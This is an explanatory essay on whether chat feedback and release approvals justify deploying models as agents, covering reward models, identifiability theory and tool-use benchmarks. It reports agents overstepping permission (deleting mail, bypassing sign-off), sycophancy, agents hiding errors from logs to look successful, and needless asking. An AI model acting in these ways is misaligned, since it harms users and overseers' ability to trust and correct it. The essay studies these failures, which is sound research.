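# Whether feedback collected for one use of an AI model justifies later, wider uses

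## What feedback and approval does a chat assistant collect, and what could carry over?

Companies that build AI chat assistants ask people to judge what the assistant writes. They use some of these judgements to train later versions to write more of what people preferred. They use others, from testers who try to make the assistant misbehave, to decide whether to release it to the public. Both kinds of feedback come from one setting, in which a person types a message and a model writes back.

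The same models now also work as agents, which means they take actions through tools over several steps, such as running code, moving files, sending mail or buying things. Leon Staufer and colleagues, who surveyed 30 agent products for the 2025 AI Agent Index, found that most of them ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, which also power the best-known chat assistants. So a company that builds an agent often starts with feedback from chat, and has to decide how much of it carries over, that is, remains valid after the conditions of use have changed. This depends on how the feedback shaped the model, what people saw when they gave it, and what anyone took it to authorise.

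### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into two steps, training a reward model on people's choices between answers and then training the assistant to score highly on that reward model.

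Preference data is a record of which of two or more outputs a person, or a model standing in for one, judged better. For example, a user writes that their inbox is full and asks for help. The model produces two replies, one with a plan to delete old mail and one asking which mail matters. An annotator reads both, and their choice between them is one piece of preference data.

The reward model takes a message and a reply and outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

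P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If reply A scores 1.0 and reply B scores 0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give each reply 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring reply 88%. To train the reward model, the developer computes a loss for each recorded choice and adjusts the model to make that loss smaller. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. In this example, the loss is about 0.47 if the annotator picked A and about 0.97 if the annotator picked B, which leads to a larger correction.

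Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 11.0 and 10.5 would also give 62%. There is no zero point at which a reply becomes acceptable, and Lambert makes the matching point about the data: the chosen reply is often just the better of the ones on show, and both may be wrong. (Comparisons have other limits, which need a longer treatment.)

In the last step the developer trains the policy, the model whose behaviour the developer wants to shape. The policy writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The developer maximises the average of r(x, y), the score of reply y to prompt x, minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The divergence measures how far the policy's replies have drifted, and β sets how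 heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce replies that score well without being good.

So if plans like A keep beating questions like B, the policy learns to propose deletion plans more often, although no mail is moved or deleted during the process. In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not determine what the model sees next. The method does not require this set-up. Lambert traces modern RLHF to experiments from 2017 in which people compared trajectories, recordings of what an agent did over a stretch of time, in Atari games. People can compare courses of action when they are shown them, but comparisons of chat replies do not include any.

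Training is now more complicated than the three-step recipe. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers now run many rounds and add training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models, and AI judges supply some of the preferences. By the time an agent is released, a given comparison about an inbox is therefore one of a great many influences on it. Outsiders don't know how much that comparison affects the agent, or even the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models.

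### Who gives the feedback, and what they had in front of them

Professional annotators produce the comparisons behind the most popular models. They usually work for data vendors, from long instructions that cover many corner cases. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator talked with the model and rated their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The developers later reduced this rating to a plain choice between the two, so strong and slight preferences left the same record. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. In the inbox case, an annotator saw a request, which they had quite possibly made up, and two text replies, but there was no inbox.

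Users who press rating buttons are judging replies to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. They usually see one reply with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and occasionally two replies side by side. But they often rate a reply before trying its advice. A user who gives reply A a thumbs-up is rating a plan, and may well not have deleted anything yet.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings can mislead. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The use had not widened, since ratings from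 chat went into a model for chat. The trouble came from using those ratings in a new way during training.

Some users contribute without judging anything. When OpenAI tries a new version on a small group, it measures usage patterns, among other things, and a company may also train models on the conversations themselves. These users saw a chat window and, somewhere, a notice or a setting about how their data is used, which raises the question of how much they consented to by continuing to use the assistant.

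Red-teamers are people or programs that deliberately try to make a system behave badly before release. They test a particular version with particular features. A red-teamer working on the chat assistant could try to get it to write a fraudulent email, but not to empty a mailbox, because it had no mailbox. Red-teamers' findings feed into an approval, which is a decision based on tests that a system may be released for a stated use. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it red-teams frontier models and those "introducing risky new product surfaces", in effect accepting that a new way of using a model can be a reason to test again.

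Testers only advise, so a company can release a model despite their concerns. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, based on informal checks rather than red-teaming. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in its trial liked it.

### What changes when the model acts

A model's deployment scope is the set of conditions it is used under: its users, tasks, tools, length of work, stakes and human oversight. Connecting the chat model to a mail account changes most of these at once.

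With tools, a model's output can be an action as well as text. Reply A only discussed deleting mail, but the model can now also issue the command that deletes it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people supervising an agent through a scripted day of mail, travel and errands. It sorts the consequences of an agent's actions into four kinds: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. A chat reply can recommend these actions but not carry them out. This difference also affects reward models, because developers typically train them on ordinary prose, as Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToolRM*.

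Some data exist on the stakes, the length of the work and the oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and on sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, typically emails to customers, but in a sample of this size that is about 8,000 calls. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did afterwards.

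The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In a turn that long, the model takes many steps, each depending on what the last one returned, and the user may see only the final result.

Human review also decreases, though not uniformly. By default, Claude Code users approve each action. New users turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. This seems fair for coding, where most mistakes can be undone, but it is less reassuring for email, where an interruption only helps if it comes before a message is deleted. Among customers' agents, 87% of calls on the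 simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. In the inbox case, the people in that position would be the correspondents whose emails disappear.

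Wang and colleagues mainly find that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. The same model can fail differently on the same task under different setups. But all 12 types of failure occurred both where users took part in every step and where the agent took the lead, which suggests that chat experience can teach us something about agents. The types stay recognisable, though their form and reach change. Incident reports cannot show how often these failures happen, because they contain only what somebody noticed and made public.

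### Evidence, permission and approval

The claim that old feedback justifies a new use can mean three things. It can mean that the feedback is evidence that the model will behave well in the new use. Evidence can be strong or weak, and nobody can grant it. It can also mean that the company has permission for the new use, because whoever was entitled to refuse has agreed. Or it can mean that the company's earlier approval for release still covers what it is releasing now.

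In the inbox case, more than one person could refuse permission. The annotator or user who preferred reply A may have agreed to let the company use that choice to improve a chat product, while the mailbox's owner decides whether an agent may use the mailbox. Neither can agree for the other, and choosing reply A doesn't give an agent permission to use anyone's mailbox.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, open with a case in which an agent's judgement is fine but it lacks permission. Emily asks the agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing of value. A test that measures only harm would pass the agent, even though she had asked only for suggestions.

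Zhang and colleagues measured this by building 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overreach and running them with four models in 24 configurations. They left the forbidden action technically possible, since being able to delete a file does not mean having permission to delete it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference, and on matched pairs of tasks the rate was similar whether the overstep would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Every task was based on a known case of overreach, so 19.2% is not the rate to expect in daily use. The results do show that an agent can have the skill to finish a task and still not respect its limits.

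Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6%. This is only a correlation, but reply B, which consulted the user, received the lower score. Agents can also ask when they don't need to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of delegation failures, counts 276 instances of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have continued.

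An agent can also have full permission to do a task without any evidence that it can do it well. Suppose the owner of the inbox tells the agent to delete whatever looks useless. This gives the agent all the permission it needs, but it isn't evidence that the agent can tell a newsletter from a contract. The 62% figure isn't either, since it is about which of two texts an annotator would prefer.

Approval can fail on its own too. Say the company tests deletion thoroughly, the results are good, and the owner agrees. If the only release decision on file covers a chat assistant, nobody responsible has yet decided that this product may go out. Conversely, a company may properly approve a mail agent, which one of its users then asks for suggestions only. The approval stands, and the agent still may not delete that user's mail. (What an approval covers in detail depends on what the testers tested.)

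Something close to the inbox case happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had for weeks used an agent called OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, with the instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. She then connected it to her real inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it deleted hundreds of messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously describes the agent as attempting to delete mail. Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that the software compressed its record of the session to make room and lost the instruction to wait. She had explicitly withheld permission, but she did have better evidence than any comparison of chat replies, because the same agent had behaved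 well for weeks on the same task for the same user. If her diagnosis is right, that evidence did not carry over to a bigger inbox.

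## What can comparisons of chat replies show about actions they never covered?

A reward model trained on chat comparisons gives a score to any text, including a deletion command. A company building a mail agent could therefore reuse the model to train the agent or to choose between its possible actions. But the score is evidence about deletion only if the comparisons had some bearing on deletion. Researchers in reward learning, who study how to infer what people want from their choices or behaviour, have worked out what different kinds of data can establish.

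### Two reward functions that fit the same comparisons

In the inbox case, the deletion plan scored 1.0 and the question about which mail matters scored 0.5. Two reward functions can give these same scores, and match on every other piece of text, but score the act of deleting the mail differently. The careful reward gives the deletion −10 and the eager reward gives it +1.

| What the agent does | Careful reward | Eager reward |
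|---|---|---|
| Asks which mail matters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writes the plan and deletes nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writes the plan and deletes the mail | −9.0 | 2.0 |

Both functions give the plan a 62% chance of being preferred to the question, so they incur the same loss whichever reply the annotator picked. Their losses are also equal on every other chat comparison, because none contains a deletion. They would still be equal after a million more comparisons of replies.

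Suppose the company now connects a mailbox and trains a policy on the eager reward. The policy learns to write the plan and carry it out, which scores 2.0. The same conduct scores −9 under the careful reward, while asking would have scored 0.5. If the careful reward describes what users want, the company has trained a harmful agent even though every comparison in its data was correct.

The numbers −10 and +1 are arbitrary. Any number for the deletion fits the chat data equally well, and any number above zero makes deleting the mail the best action.

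### What unlimited data would still leave open

This kind of problem is called partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit the data and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how far the problem extends for the main kinds of data. They describe a task by its states, actions and dynamics, which are the probabilities τ(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to each next state s′. Each such step is a transition, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to every transition. They assume unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the mathematical model of choice specifies, so their results are an upper limit on what any method could learn.

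Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy. So for each kind of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward would not affect the data, and whether those changes would alter the best policy.

One such change, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. The discount γ is a factor below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. If Φ is 5 for a half-sorted inbox and 0 for every other state, the agent gets extra reward for getting the inbox half sorted and loses it on moving to another state. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the run began, so the best policy stays the same.

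Another is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average over those outcomes fixed. An outcome with probability zero contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can take any value.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a slippery grid to show how reward functions that are interchangeable in one environment can differ in another. An agent that tries to step right lands to the right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each landing, for an average of 1. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, so the two are interchangeable on this grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right, where the first function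 gives 1 and the second gives −1.

#### Comparisons of trajectories

Skalse and colleagues' results on preference data are encouraging as long as conditions stay the same. If people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. When people choose between taking a step and doing nothing, the logarithm of the odds that they choose the step is its reward, up to a known scale. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. If people compare only whole runs from the start, their choices also leave undetermined the rewards of transitions that no run can reach, and they determine the other rewards only up to a limited kind of potential shaping.

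Comparisons of this sort rule out S′-redistribution. If people compared a run that lands straight with one that lands on a diagonal, those judging by the first reward function would choose each run half the time, while those judging by the second would choose the diagonal run about 95% of the time.

In the inbox example, deletion is an impossible transition. It has probability zero because no mailbox is attached to the chat window, so comparisons of replies don't determine its reward. Real data are finite, so they also leave the rewards of some possible actions undetermined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry comparisons identify differences in reward only within the range of comparisons that people actually made.

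#### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result about using a learned reward under changed dynamics (their Theorem 4.2). For any true reward R₁, training dynamics τ₁ and new dynamics τ₂, and any choice of a number L(s, a) for each state and action, there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and whose average under τ₂ equals L(s, a) wherever the two dynamics differ. For each such state and action, R₂ has to satisfy two linear equations, one fixing its average under τ₁ and the other under τ₂. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

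The consequences for transfer depend on two conditions. First, S′-redistribution must leave the data unchanged. This is true of anything that can be computed from a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of taking an action in a state and then following some policy. That includes expert demonstrations, under the standard models of how experts act. Second, the reward must be able to depend on the next state. If it depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution cannot change it, and the result no longer holds.

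Comparisons of trajectories do not meet the theorem's first condition, so the theorem does not show that preference data are useless when the dynamics change. It does apply when a company infers rewards from recordings of how people handle their mail.

Skalse and Abate extend the result to rewards inferred from behaviour. They prove that if the dynamics change, even in a single state, then for any true reward, some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour are as far apart from each other under the new dynamics as their distance measure allows. They prove the same for a change of discount. Suppose a route passes through a halfway point, and someone raises the reward for reaching that point by 90 and lowers the reward for leaving it by 100. At a discount of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 and cancels the gain. At 0.99, it counts as 99, so the changes make the route 9 worse.

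This example applies to preference data if people compare only whole runs. The change is a potential shaping that makes no change at the starting state, and comparisons of whole runs cannot rule out changes of that kind. So preference data from short tasks could mislead a developer who moves to longer tasks and gives later results more weight.

Learned rewards can also transfer, under narrower conditions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) considers rewards that depend only on the state. Let P be the matrix of an expert's transition probabilities between states, and I the identity matrix. If the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, the reward learned from that expert is correct up to a constant and transfers to all dynamics. Roughly, the condition means that the expert's movements don't end up in separate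 regions with no way between them. The paper uses random matrices to argue that large environments almost always satisfy it.

Varied data also help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm chooses several dynamics for an expert to act under. The learned reward then transfers to unseen dynamics, with some bias from whatever the chosen ones didn't cover. The study covers only small, finite environments with linear rewards, but feedback that a company gathers under varied conditions plausibly supports more later uses than the same amount gathered under one. To learn about deletion, the company would still need feedback on tasks that involve a mailbox.

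### Treating the reward as a clue

A standard reward model scores a deletion without indicating whether the data supported that score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in the context the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The designer may never have considered what behaviour those rewards would produce elsewhere.

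In their model a reward is a list of weights on features of behaviour, such as metres of grass crossed. Write w̃ for the weights the designer specified, w\* for the weights the designer truly wants, and φ̃ for the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The probability of specifying w̃ is proportional to exp(β w\*·φ̃), where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

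P(w\* given w̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is what the agent believed beforehand, and Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have specified.

In the inbox example, one of the formula's features is the number of deleted messages. In a chat window that number is zero whatever reward the designer picks, so the weight on deletion is multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z, and it drops out. If the agent starts by assigning equal probability to weights of −10 and +1, and nothing links that weight to the others, the chat data leave those probabilities unchanged. The paper deals with rewards that a designer writes down, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model trained on annotators' choices.

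Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world called Lavaland, where a robot has to cross a grid to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass. The designer's training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about and had not penalized. In one version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain. In another, two sets of sensors gave matching readings during training but differed on lava, which one set registered as the target and the other as grass. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no indicator for lava.

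A robot that followed the designer's reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that accounted for the context in which the designer chose the reward, and planned cautiously, largely avoided the lava when given indicators of terrain type, and it also did better than the literal robot when given raw measurements. Both robots did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. That setup is the closest to a language-based reward model, which also converts its input into learned categories before scoring it.

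A cautious agent samples reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the action whose worst score among them is highest. In the inbox case, deleting the mail has a worst score of −9, asking has 0.5, and writing the plan without acting on it has 1.0, so the cautious agent only writes the plan. An agent that maximised the average score would instead delete the mail if it thought the eager reward was more than about 91% likely.

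Comparisons determine only differences in reward, but the worst case also depends on where each reward function has its zero, so the planner needs a reference point. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' trials, measuring each option against average behaviour in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it once for the whole route.

This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as firmly as unfamiliar bad ones, and a mail agent built this way would refuse a lot of useful work. The method also fails if the agent's starting beliefs leave out the true reward, and the experiments used simulated designers and linear rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the method well. In the inbox case, asking people once to choose between a run that stops at the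 plan and one that goes on to delete the mail would nearly settle which reward is right. They would prefer the deletion about once in 22,000 choices under the careful reward and 73% of the time under the eager reward.

### When people see only part of what happened

A company could follow this advice by collecting comparisons of agent runs. But the results on trajectories assume that people see everything that matters in the runs they compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The reward learned through RLHF then measures how good each run looks to the person.

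For example, suppose a mail agent reports that the inbox is tidy, and the reviewer sees only the report. The agent has either archived the old mail, which is worth 2 to the reviewer, or deleted it, which is worth −10. If the reviewer thinks archiving is 90% likely, the report's expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8. Archiving and deleting therefore both get a reward of 0.8, which is higher than the 0.5 for asking. The policy learns to report a tidy inbox, and the reward doesn't discourage it from deleting mail to do so.

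Lang and colleagues prove that this leads to specific kinds of failure. If each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of two problems when compared with a truly best policy. In what the paper calls deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best one, and people overrate it more. In overjustification, people underrate it less, but its real performance is worse.

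Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. A missing message could mean that the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. If the reader of the log is not suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide errors. In the companion example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and an agent whose reader is too suspicious learns to fill the log with detail the reader would rather not see.

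One remedy is to build the person's limited view into the training, and Lang and colleagues give the exact condition under which this works. Even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs, the data cannot rule out any change to the rewards that never alters the expected value of what the person sees. In the tidy-inbox example, the developer may know about the 90% belief and still learn only that 0.9 × (value of archiving) + 0.1 × (value of deleting) = 0.8. Values of 2 and −10 fit, and so do 0 and 8. Lang and colleagues tested the standard and adjusted methods with a simulated person in four settings of their software examples. The standard method never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three settings. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain.

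Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. The developer may also be wrong about the dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how those errors affect beliefs about the state and, through them, the reward.

For a company moving from chat to agents, the lack of feedback on actions is probably more pressing than the theorems about dynamics. Users already rate the final messages of agents whose intermediate steps they haven't read. These ratings are feedback on agents, but they share a weakness with chat feedback because the raters saw only text. Showing reviewers the tool calls and the resulting state of the mailbox would help more than collecting more ratings of final messages.

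### Good at what?

The mathematical work assumes that people have one true reward function, which the data reveal more or less completely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that annotators comparing replies judge how good each one is as a reply, for instance how well it follows the instructions, rather than what is good overall or for the user's life as a whole. A reward model built from such judgements can guide behaviour in the context where annotators made them, but the authors expect it to generalise poorly to other contexts.

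On this view, the annotator who preferred the deletion plan judged it the better reply to someone with a full inbox. Deciding whether to delete someone's mail belongs to a different role, closer to that of a secretary with access to the files. The standards for that role include checking before doing anything final, keeping to the task, and respecting the people whose mail it is. Nobody asked the annotator to take up that role, so they may have no hidden rating of the deletion itself for a better method to extract.

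Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models in narrow contexts such as travel planning or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort or quality and a single score can represent the result. For a system that works across contexts, they consider reward models that take the context into account, for instance by weighing values differently in each mode that a user selects. They see this as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. For general assistants, they propose standards that suit the assistant's social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their argument and adds that preference data do not update as users and norms change after deployment.

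The argument gives good reasons not to treat a preference between replies as a preference between actions, but it is less decisive about how much is lost by doing so. Good replies and good secretarial work both require honesty and attention to what the person asked for, so judgements of one may provide a fair amount of evidence about the other. The paper predicts that reward models will generalise poorly and supports this with argument and citations, but does not test it.

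### Pretrained knowledge can fill the gap

Chat comparisons don't determine the reward for deletion, but a reward model trained on them could still get deletion right. The theorems treat a reward function as a table in which every entry can vary freely. In practice, a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about lost files, backups and people who regretted deleting something. Although the careful and eager rewards fit the comparisons equally well, such a model may be far more likely to learn a reward close to one than the other.

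In theory, a learned reward could still transfer to situations its training data didn't cover. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the states reachable in training and in use are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some answers when the data allow several. Skalse and Abate consider whether assumptions could make transfer work. Assuming that the true reward is of a likely kind isn't enough, because every true reward has a misleading counterpart that fits the same behaviour. The learner must also be restricted to likely rewards, so that it can't choose the counterpart. If people's real wishes tend to be simple and the learner favours simple rewards, the learned reward may well be close to the true one.

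*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small demonstration in which a reward was learned from behaviour in an open grid, assuming that the reward had a simple structure, and then used to train a policy for a blocked grid. That policy scored −1.252, almost the same as the −1.250 of a policy trained on the true reward. Keeping the old policy unchanged would have scored −1.285. Two earlier methods, which made wrong assumptions about the reward, scored −1.355 and −1.324, worse than not retraining at all. The developer of a real agent has no true reward to check such assumptions against.

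Pretrained knowledge could also be a poor substitute for the missing comparisons in the inbox case. A language model processes a deletion command as text, and that text resembles the deletion plans that annotators preferred. The reward model might have learned that destroying someone's mail without asking is bad, or that tidying decisively is better than asking questions. The recorded choices are mild evidence for the second. General knowledge about deletion also doesn't include what a particular user wants to keep.

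The company might give tools to the policy it trained on chat, without reusing the reward model. No score for deletion then enters the training, so the theorems about rewards have little direct bearing. The policy's behavior depends on how habits learned in conversation extend to actions, which in turn depends on the pretrained model and everything else in the training.

The theorems don't establish how often a reward model trained on chat prefers the right action, or how a policy trained on chat behaves once it has tools, so both need to be tested by experiment. The most informative test of the reward model would compare two runs with the same wording that differ only in what the agent did, so that the model couldn't choose correctly just by preferring good prose.

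## How accurately do reward models built for chat judge tool use and long tasks?

Researchers test how well a chat reward model judges tool calls and agent runs by having it score pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better output the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

Most of these tests cover two kinds of evaluator. A scalar reward model, like the one in the inbox case, scores one output at a time. A judge is a general language model, such as GPT-5, that reads a pair of outputs and picks one. A company that distrusts its chat reward model might use a judge instead, so judges' accuracy on the same pairs matters too.

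### Single tool calls

Agarwal and colleagues at IBM built FC-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,500 user requests. Each request comes with a list of tools, a correct tool call and an incorrect one. In one example, the correct call sets a player count to 6 and the incorrect one sets it to 5. The pairs contain only tool calls, so a reward model can't identify the correct call by preferring good writing.

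Of the incorrect responses, 650 contain a wrong value like this one, 403 name the wrong tool, and 245 make too many or too few calls. Most of the rest leave out a setting or give it in the wrong form.

The IBM team tested eight reward models that had done well on an older chat benchmark, and six judges. All six judges scored above 80%. Most of the reward models scored lower, though a few did well. The team also trained its own reward models, called ToolRM, on 180,000 examples of correct and incorrect calls. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every other evaluator, and the version with 1.5 billion beat a judge with 120 billion. ToolRM uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as chat reward models, which suggests that the chat models' weakness comes mainly from their data, not their method.

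ToolRM had an advantage in this test. Nearly three-quarters of the incorrect calls came from models that had also supplied errors for its training, and almost half came from one very small model, so ToolRM may partly have learned to recognize errors typical of those models. But it also improved results on five other tool-use benchmarks, where average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 64.4% when the largest version picked the best of 32 attempts by a small agent model.

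Agarwal and colleagues don't break the reward models' scores down by type of error, so their results don't show which mistakes the chat models miss most. But they did examine the errors that remained after ToolRM was used to choose among 32 attempts by another small model. Total errors fell from 742 to 573, with wrong values still the most common at 231. However, cases where the model called a tool when none suited the request rose from 185 to 210. ToolRM seems to favour making some call over making none, so using it to train an agent could encourage unnecessary calls, which would be risky if the agent can delete mail.

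A harder test reversed the ranking of judges and reward models. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) argued in *One Model to Critique Them All* that FC-RewardBench's wrong answers were too easy for strong evaluators and that it left out multi-turn conversations. They built 2,983 pairs that included such conversations, with wrong answers from seven leading models. Two general scalar reward models scored 71.2% and 70.2%, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the leading general models used as judges, scored 64.2%. The team's best reward model, also called ToolRM, scored 71.9%.

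The scoring rule explains at least some of this reversal. Li and colleagues counted a judge as right only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, while a scalar model had to be right only once. A judge that knew the answer to half the pairs and guessed the rest would be right 75% of the time in any one order, but would score 62.5% under this rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of evaluator is better. The two chat reward models got about three pairs in ten wrong, and about four in ten when the task ran over several turns.

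### Whole runs

Every tool call in a run can be correct and the run can still go wrong, for example because the agent ignored a change of instructions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of whole runs. Both runs in a pair answer the same request with the same tools. The pairs cover harmful requests, requests for which no available tool is suitable, complex planning, and recovery from errors.

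About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered agent runs. The team made the others by introducing mistakes, sometimes by editing the agent's messages but not its tool calls. A panel of three language models labelled the runs. Two people then independently judged a sample of the pairs, and their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best evaluator, a judge called Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, and the best scalar reward model, Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 69.21%. Accuracy varied widely between situations. On the 51 pairs about harmful requests, the scalar models scored between 49% and 59%, near chance, and the judges ranged from 40.69% for a mid-sized Qwen model to 84.80% for GPT-5. Qwen-Plus scored only 55.88% on these pairs, so a company that picked its evaluator by the average would get one that does little better than chance on refusals. But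 GPT-5 scored only 45.82% on the hardest multi-turn planning. Newer judges would probably do better, but a company would still have to check each kind of situation separately.

Wang and colleagues also read through the evaluators' mistakes and found several recurring patterns. In one, when no tool was needed, evaluators often scored an agent that simply answered below one that made pointless tool calls. The team attributes this to evaluators having learned to treat more tool use as more help. An agent trained on such scores could learn to make irrelevant calls.

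Evaluators also overlooked violations that came late. Suppose a mail agent spends nine turns sorting newsletters and then, at the user's request, forwards a colleague's private medical messages to a stranger. If the evaluator judges the run by its overall helpfulness, the nine good turns can outweigh the tenth. The benchmark's labels are instead based on the worst unsafe episode in a run, which is clearly the better rule for actions that nobody can undo.

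Weak evaluators also tended to prefer runs that completed the original plan even after the user changed the instructions. For example, the owner of an inbox might ask the agent to delete old mail, then say halfway through to keep everything from the landlord. On harmful requests, these evaluators preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools to one that refused on principle. That reason no longer applies once a company gives the agent the tools, though it may sound honest.

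Accuracy also fell as inputs got longer. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges declined most steeply, probably because they have to read both runs at once. The benchmark's runs average about 11 turns, which is short compared with the longest runs of coding agents.

### The same reward models on chat and on agent runs

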